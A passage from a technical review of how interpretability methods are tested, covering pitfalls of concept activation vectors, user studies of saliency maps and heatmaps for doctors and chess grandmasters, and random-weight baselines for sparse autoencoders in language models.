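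The measure of agreement between layers is |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers whose score is above the random reference. It is 0.5 if three of four layers are above the reference, and 1 if all layers agree. The mean was 0.87 on ImageNet and 0.84 on Elements, but 14% and 23% of the results, respectively, were 0.5 or lower. Layers usually agree, but not often enough to rely on a single layer. A disagreement may not be an error, because different layers can represent different aspects of a concept.

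Concepts can also overlap within a layer. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, but "red" also got a high score. Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use red, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. That shows the network didn't need red, but red could still have raised the logit, since every red object was a triangle. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the change in the logit would test this more directly.

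The cosine similarity between CAVs is a simple check for overlap. It was slightly positive for "red" and "triangle" in this version, and when the two always occurred together, it was nearly as high as the similarity of a concept with itself. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so a step towards "red" may also be a step away from "blue".

In a convolutional layer, a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. The user can check this by arranging the CAV's entries in the shape of the layer and computing the length of the vector at each position. For a CAV made from pictures with stripes on the left, the length is close to zero on the right, so that side contributes almost nothing to the score. Such CAVs are useful for testing whether a concept's position matters to the classifier. For the class "striped triangles on the left",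 the concept "stripes on the left" had a high score, but the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from random.

Concept scores can look plausible even when the CAVs behind them are unreliable, as a test on skin cancer showed. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognize melanoma, with an AUC of 0.91, and used medical signs such as irregular blood vessels as concepts. Many scores agreed across layers, and irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But with random comparison pictures, the CAVs for these signs were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using comparison pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign raised the accuracy to 60% to 75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings were then often the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive similarity only with the CAV for irregular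 ones. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores.

Someone can also cheat by choosing comparison pictures that push a concept score up or down. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack.

### The separating direction and the concept's direction

Even without a biased comparison set, a linear classifier can give the wrong direction. It is trained to separate two sets of activations, and the direction that separates them best may not be the direction in which activations change when the concept is added. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues call everything unrelated to the concept a distractor and show that classifiers use distractors to improve the separation.

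A layer might have two activations, where the concept adds 1 to the first and doesn't change the second. Brightness, which is unrelated to the concept, changes both together.

| | Dark picture | Bright picture | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| With the concept | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

The first activation alone doesn't separate the two sets, but the first minus the second is always 0 without the concept and 1 with it. The classifier with the widest gap between the sets is therefore perfectly accurate, but its CAV is proportional to (1, −1), while the concept's own direction is (1, 0). If a logit's gradient is (1, 2), adding the concept raises the logit by 1 per unit. But the sensitivity along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

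Pahde and colleagues give a general formula for two activations. If the concept's direction is (1, 0) and distractor noise with a variance of 1 lies along (sin τ, cos τ), the vector that minimizes the remaining noise is proportional to

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

where σ² is the variance of additional noise in each activation. With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.125, this gives (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the true direction.

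The units of the activations can have a similar effect. Suppose the concept and the CAV both point along (1, 1), and someone multiplies the first activation by 10. The concept's direction becomes (10, 1). But the CAV becomes (0.1, 1), because an unpenalized logistic regression fitted to the rescaled activations makes the same predictions with its first weight divided by 10. The two directions are now 79 degrees apart. Scaling the activations before fitting the classifier reduced this error in experiments, but didn't remove it.

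They fix this by subtracting the mean activation for images without the concept from the mean for images with it. In the table, this gives (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), the correct direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues also use this difference of means, for speed.

To test the remedy, Pahde and colleagues trained three networks on ten classes of computer-drawn birds, each defined by a single part, with all other parts chosen at random. A network had to use that part to recognize the class, so the part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. CAVs computed as a difference of means gave the most extreme score possible for all three networks, while CAVs from linear classifiers did so for only one. In a VGG16 network, the CAVs from linear classifiers gave some wings a negative influence on the class that wings defined.

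In three datasets with a known true direction, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the linear classifier's direction was in every convolutional layer of VGG16, although the classifier separated the pictures better. High classifier accuracy therefore shows that a layer contains information about the concept, but not that the CAV is the right direction for a sensitivity test.

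The difference of means works only if the distractor is unrelated to the concept. If the concept pictures had also been brighter on average, their mean would have included the extra brightness, and so would the CAV.

### Scores that include a concept's neighbours

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that every method that examines concepts one at a time can give a concept a high score because it correlates with another concept the model relies on. If a brain-scan model relies on sex, and sex correlates with income in the patient data, "income" can get a high score too. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

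ICON considers all the labelled concepts and the outcome together. It finds the mix of concepts and the mix of activations that vary together most strongly, removes what they explain, and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1% to the explained variance. It then divides this variance among the concepts, starting with whichever has the most weight in the mix. If sex alone explains 30% of a layer's variance, income alone 12%, and both together 31%, ICON assigns 30% to sex and the remaining 1% to income. It reports the variance the concepts can't explain as a separate share.

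Rane and colleagues first used simulated images, where they could change each concept to compute its true importance. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the network. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to CAVs, because the true values are shares of variance and TCAV scores are not.

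The next experiment is stronger evidence about CAVs, because the network stayed the same while the test images changed. The researchers trained a network on skin images without microscope lens artefacts. They pasted the artefact into more and more of the melanoma test images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers. The CAV scores from a classifier and from the difference of means both stayed high and drifted without a clear pattern.

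They repeated the test with a timestamp that correlated with the lens artefact, on a network that had learned to use the artefact but had never seen a timestamp. The difference of means gave the timestamp about 9% of the importance. The ordinary CAV gave it from 0.5% to 11%, and the figure changed sharply between test sets that differed only slightly. An equal division among the 18 concepts and classes would have given it 5.6%.

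Rane and colleagues treat any importance above zero as an error here, since the network couldn't have learned to rely on something absent from its training data. This is too strict for a sensitivity test, because an unfamiliar artefact can still change a logit. Watermarks, for example, affected networks that Clark and colleagues had trained without them. But that sensitivity can't explain why the score changed with the test set when the network stayed the same.

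ICON assigns shared variance to the dominant concept by convention, so it can credit the wrong concept when two nearly always occur together. It also measures what a layer contains, which the network may not use, so the last layer is the most informative about the network's answer.

The researchers tested ICON on brain scans, comparing it with linear classifiers but not with CAVs. ICON identified sex as the main concept behind a network's predictions of binge drinking. To check this, they retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This kind of follow-up is worth doing after any concept test.

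### What to run and report

A tester should run the following checks and publish the results with the score.

- **Concept pictures.** Collect two sets from different sources and report the score for each. If they disagree, the score probably reflects something particular to one set.
- **Random concepts.** Put many random sets through the whole procedure and report how many match or exceed the concept's score. Allow for the number of tests, since 200 tests at the 5% level produce about ten false positives.
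- **Sampling.** Give the number of runs, the number of pictures in each, and the mean and spread of the scores. Show the individual sensitivities too, because they reveal how many photographs are close to zero. With α-TCAV, state how α was chosen.
- **Direction and layer.** Test several layers, using both a linear classifier and the difference of means. Report the classifier's accuracy on new pictures, and any result that changes sign.
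- **Overlap and position.** Compare the CAV with those for related and opposite concepts, and plot its length at each position. If enough labels are available, analyse the concepts together.
- **Random weights.** Repeat the test on several copies of the network with different random weights. The CAV may still be accurate, because untrained filters respond to colours and edges, and a single copy can give an extreme score by chance. Averaged over many copies, however, "striped" should not favour "zebra".
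- **A direct change.** Add the concept to some photographs, remove it from others, and measure the logit. This is how Storås and colleagues found the effect of instruments that TCAV had missed.

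## Testing whether an explanation helps a person

The tests so far mostly compare an explanation with the network it explains. An explanation can pass them all and still not help the person who reads it. An auditor may misread a correct map, or miss the one important region because it is small. The auditor may also have made up their mind from the network's prediction before looking at the map.

### Three levels of evaluation

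Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to the explanation's real use.

- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for quality, such as a deletion score.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.
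- Application-grounded evaluation observes the intended users at their own work, such as doctors making diagnoses.

Benchmarks like BAM and ROAR are at the first level. They are cheap to run, but researchers still have to show that a good result predicts usefulness to people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem. Whether it does may depend on the task, since a doctor at a bedside has much less time to study an explanation than a scientist with a large dataset. For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task.

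He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, think it is too early to test explanations against human understanding, because current methods don't accurately reveal what a model has learned. In their experiments, choosing explanation methods for faithfulness also made spurious correlations easier to detect. That is a good reason to test faithfulness first, but tests with people are still needed afterwards.

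### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues included a human-grounded test in their work on TCAV. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption 30% of the time. With 100% noise, every caption was random.

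A network could learn to use the caption, the object or both. To find out which, the researchers measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, the results suggested that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the noise in the training captions, so networks trained with more reliable captions had learned less about what cucumbers look like.

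The TCAV scores closely followed these results. The researchers made one CAV from each class's photographs and another from captions with all the other pixels shuffled. The picture score was high for cabs at every noise level and rose with the noise for cucumbers.

Kim and colleagues call this an approximate ground truth. Accuracy without captions shows how well a network can do when the caption is missing, but the same network may rely on the caption when there is one. Photographs with contradictory captions, such as a cab with the caption "cucumber", would have tested this more directly. This doubt doesn't arise with 100% noise, because a random caption can't help a network predict the class.

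The researchers then showed saliency maps to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw maps from only one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. Workers did six tasks each, one for every combination of the three classes and two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

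Workers identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more to the network trained without noise. They saw no clear difference for the network trained on random captions, although those captions were useless. Whenever one method's maps led workers to the right answer, the other method's maps didn't, so comparing the two wouldn't have helped.

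The experiment doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the workers misread correct ones. High-contrast letters may draw attention even if the rest of the picture has more attribution in total. The experiment also isn't a fair comparison of saliency maps and TCAV, because no workers saw the TCAV scores.

### Asking people to reject a defective model

Adebayo and colleagues came closer to an engineer's real task in their 2020 debugging study. They planted four kinds of bug and compared the maps from 15 methods.

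| Bug | How the researchers planted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods gave weight to the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training photographs | The maps of mislabelled photographs barely changed |
| Reset weights | Randomized a trained VGG-16 from the top layer down | Guided backpropagation and similar methods ignored the upper layers |
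| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | Many maps looked like those of a network trained on clothes |

The first network classified 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests as "bird" and "dog" respectively, so it had clearly learned to use the background. For 13 of the methods, the SSIM between the maps and a mask that covered only the background was between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08, but both did well in a looser comparison with each method's own map of the empty background.

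Wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers compared each mislabelled photograph's map with one from a network that had learned the correct label, and the SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99. As in the label randomization test, some of this similarity may be correct. But because the maps are so similar, an engineer can't use them to find the mislabelled photographs.

In the human part of the study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They looked at photographs of dogs alongside a network's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The networks classified ten dog breeds. One network was normal, and the others had bugs like those in the table,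 except that the network with wrong labels was trained on entirely random labels.

Participants firmly rejected the networks with random labels or a reset top layer, as well as the normal network when it had to classify unfamiliar breeds. They did so mainly because of wrong predictions, and rarely because of the maps.

The network with spurious backgrounds was a better test of the maps. In its training data, every beagle was in a canyon and every pug on a highway. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its predictions would have been little help in telling whether it relied on them. The table gives the mean ratings.

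| Map | Normal network | Network with spurious backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps were much less willing to recommend the defective network, although some still did. With integrated gradients, participants rated it slightly higher than the normal one. The maps may have contributed to the lower ratings, since most participants said the highlights were not where they expected. However, the study had no group without maps, and the odd backgrounds in the photographs could have made people suspicious even without them.

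Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognize the dogs. Someone who can't judge the predictions might pay more attention to the maps, but would also know less about where the highlights should be.

### A cue that nobody suspects

In these experiments, the researchers knew which bug they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

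The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one category. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other categories:

spurious score = (images that move to the cue's category) / (images that received the cue)

If adding the tag to 100 hand X-rays makes the network classify 90 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as defective if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1.

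They then compared saliency maps of tagged images with a mask that marked only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM for a network that used the tag and for one that did not.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
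| Dogs, uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. With gradient maps of dogs, the match was even slightly better for the network that did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a bug unless the engineer can compare the map with one from a normal network. The maps were also unreliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

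If the images an engineer inspects don't contain the tag, no map of them can highlight it. Maps from normal and defective networks did differ on such images, with an SSIM of only 0.35 to 0.39 on untagged hand X-rays for three of the four methods. But if she has only one network, she has no normal maps to compare, and she couldn't identify the tag from the difference anyway.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, though not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the maps. But when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores didn't distinguish the defective network from the normal one. ACE discovers concepts automatically, but its segmentation step isolated the tag in just 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

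In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. All of them rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, again from 1 to 5. The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
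|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the defective network. Without the warning, people who saw explanations rated it lower than people who saw only predictions, but their median rating of 3 means they were undecided. The influential training images didn't help people tell the networks apart, since both networks got a 3.

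### What this means for an audit

An auditor usually needs to find faults that nobody has listed. If a tag appears in 1% of the images and the auditor inspects maps of 50 randomly chosen ones, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them contains the tag. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to inspect 299. Even then, the auditor has to notice the tag, realize that it shouldn't matter and look at the map for the right category.

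Once the auditor suspects a tag, the spurious score is better evidence than a saliency map. Maps would be more useful for finding tags the auditor doesn't yet suspect, but they did poorly at this. An auditor should therefore examine the data as well as the maps, checking which hospital, scanner or photographer each image came from and whether these sources differ between categories.

### Heatmaps for eye doctors

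In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues at Google ran an application-grounded test on diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Kim and colleagues had studied with TCAV. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images from 1,612 patients, either unaided, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, or with both the chart and an integrated gradients heatmap. The chart-only condition let the researchers separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the prediction.

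The table gives the results for detecting at least moderate disease. Sensitivity is the share of such cases that doctors caught, and specificity is the share of other cases that they ruled out.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the gain came from the grades. If 100 of 1,000 patients had at least moderate disease, then at these average rates, adding the heatmap to the grades would catch about one more of those 100 and wrongly flag about five more of the other 900. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

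On the full five-grade scale, grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate for patients with the disease but less accurate for patients without it (P = 0.006). This matters in screening, where most patients are healthy. About 70% of the images in the study showed no disease, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that a heatmap highlights something even in a healthy eye, which a doctor may take for a sign of disease.

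Heatmaps may be more useful in difficult cases. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes what seems to be an earlier version of the study, with nine doctors and 1,804 images. For patients with the disease, accuracy was 47.5% unaided, 56.9% with grades, and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps. The heatmaps helped most when the network was uncertain, the image was poor, or there were signs that doctors often missed, such as laser scars.

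Accuracy also depended on the doctor's expertise. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports unaided accuracies of 46.3% for general ophthalmologists and 62.3% for retina specialists, compared with 57.9% for the network. With help, the general ophthalmologists matched the network and the specialists outperformed it.

Doctors became more confident with each added form of help, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the heatmap had helped. They also took longer with more help, although they sped up during the study. A fourth condition with meaningless heatmaps would have shown whether the content of the maps mattered or doctors just looked more carefully when shown one.

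Google's public announcement, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), reports that predictions and heatmaps increased accuracy and confidence, but it omits the harm to accuracy for healthy patients. In both of its examples of doctors catching disease they had earlier missed, the doctors had seen the grades without the heatmaps.

A 2025 study of the same disease, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used a different kind of explanation. Its network adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so the patches with the most evidence are part of the calculation itself. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, decided whether each image showed any disease. They worked first unaided, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and in a third task with both of these plus up to 12 boxes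 around the most important patches.

The researchers told the doctors that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, because the network also drew boxes when it mistook a healthy eye for a diseased one. Such a box would be faithful to the network but could still mislead a doctor, as may have happened with Google's heatmaps. Because the study had so few readers, and half of them were involved in the research, independent doctors need to confirm the improvement claimed in the title.

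### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

An explanation can also teach people something that a model has learned and they haven't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Been Kim, tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

Like TCAV, their method represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, but it finds concepts automatically instead of having people choose them. It searches for a vector with few non-zero entries that fits the sequences of moves AlphaZero considers. The researchers kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did.

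Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then took a test. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers report the results as anonymous percentages, from which readers can calculate the number of puzzles.

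| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, though one of them by only one puzzle. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept put space and active pieces ahead of material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in another afterwards. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose a different one, so the scores may understate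 what they had learned.

The larger problem is that the test had no control group. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as its tendency to give up material, rather than the particular concepts. Including final puzzles based on concepts they hadn't studied would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If they had improved just as much on those puzzles, the concept vectors would explain little of the improvement.

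## Random baselines for features found inside language models

Nobody can list in advance everything a language model has learned, so researchers often let a program find the concepts in its activations. Since 2023 they have mostly used sparse autoencoders. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) asked whether a saliency method would produce equally convincing maps from a network that had learned nothing, and the same question applies to sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2018 work as the precedent for its test.

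### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces an activation for every token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The method assumes that a layer can store more concepts than it has numbers, because only a few concepts are active at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a standard set of tests for autoencoders, give the basic design:

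h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation, h lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first line is the encoder, which decides when a feature is active. The second is the decoder, whose columns are the features' directions. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

so it rewards an accurate copy and penalizes the use of many features. A popular variant, TopK, simply keeps the k strongest.

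Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The penalty is smaller when only the third is used, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. Each direction resembles a CAV, except that nobody chose the concept.

Somebody still has to work out what each feature means, and a dictionary can hold tens of thousands. Researchers have automated this as well.

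1. Find passages in which the feature is strongly active.
2. Show them to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model the description and a mixture of new passages. In "detection", it says which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it says whether the marked tokens are the right ones.
4. Score the description by how well these answers match the feature's real activity.

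A feature that responds only to the word "tasks" can get a perfect score. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, because SAEBench uses ten random passages and four that activate the feature.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had numbers, and kept 32 active. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

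- the trained model
- the same model before any training
- a model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word looked different every time it appeared.

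A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described and scored 100 features per autoencoder. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between trained and random models than between either and the control. The interpretability gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

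The features of the trained and random models differed in ways that the average interpretability score did not reflect. In the random models, one feature responded to "small", another to "tasks", and a third to the letters "lat" in "latimes" and "Dovlatov". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens by computing its entropy. Hedström and colleagues use the same formula for a map's complexity; here it is applied to the share of the activity that falls on each token. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and good descriptions. In the random models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to be.

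### What a random network keeps

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations and leave open which matters more. The first is that the structure is already in the text. If an activation is x = Dz, where z contains a few active concepts and D their directions, then multiplying by any weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few concepts are active, although their directions change. The second explanation is that the architecture adds sparsity. The researchers passed sparse artificial data and plain noise through a small random network. Before this step, an autoencoder could rebuild the sparse data with far less feature activity than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, so the network's output was fairly sparse for both inputs.

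The control favours the first explanation for the interpretability scores. It had the same architecture, but its scores fell to chance when words no longer had consistent vectors. An autoencoder that finds word features in a random transformer may therefore be describing that transformer correctly, much as a saliency map of a random image network may correctly highlight the digit.

The parallel with the 2018 work is also inexact. Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image, and a map that stayed the same could not depend on what had changed. Here, the researchers fitted a new autoencoder to each network and compared average scores, not the features. The scores stayed similar although the features became simpler. This is good evidence that a high score doesn't show that a network has learned anything, but weak evidence against autoencoders. The paper's original title, "Sparse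 autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", was accordingly replaced with one about the failure of the metrics.

Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the model's training. The autoencoders from the trained model did only slightly better on interpretability, but the difference was clearer on other measures. For example, they did much better on sparse probing, which picks the few features whose activity differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, then trains a classifier on those features alone.

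Part of that lead comes from the language model itself. A classifier that used the layer's activations directly was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so an autoencoder had more information to find in the trained model. The 84% also shows how much information about a text remains in the activations of a network that has learned nothing.

### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an autoencoder needs to learn its features. They first built artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as in real models. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, and the fourth,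 TopK, recovered 43%.

The common directions explain much of this gap, but not all of it. With the frequencies used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can miss nearly all the others and still reconstruct its input fairly well. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none.

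The researchers then turned to real language models and held part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. Freezing the decoder leaves the features with random directions, and freezing the encoder leaves them with random patterns of activity. A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing tests whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

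| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize their results by saying that random baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores, since the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across several layers, models and designs, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had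 an interpretability score above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If r is a random starting direction and f an unrelated concept, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that the limit leaves practically no chance of matching a given concept exactly, but a partial match could be enough to edit the model's answers. Their best response to this problem is a test with a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the coefficient of f at about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

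### What the tests can detect

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, made two damaged copies of a published autoencoder for the same layer. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the features. The other had entirely random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

| Autoencoder | Interpretability | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
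|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the results of the first two tests, because they use only the encoder. The frozen decoder's good probing results are therefore less surprising, since its encoder was free to learn. When neither the encoder nor the decoder had learned anything, scores fell on all six benchmarks Chanin ran. The interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". The probing score of 0.744 is well above chance, and Chanin warns that someone could mistake it for a weak but meaningful result.

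The same audit casts doubt on another SAEBench result, that autoencoders from the trained model also did better at spurious correlation removal. This test checks whether switching off a few features can stop a biased classifier from using gender to predict a profession. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on this test. Sparse probing scores followed the dictionaries' true quality much more closely, so the probing result is more reliable.

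### Looking beyond the average score

Later work tests whether individual features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 from different random starts. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 autoencoders, where a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. This check can expose a problem that interpretability scores miss, because a feature can have a plausible description without reappearing in other runs. Unstable features aren't necessarily noise, however. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every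 run, but each autoencoder divided it up differently.

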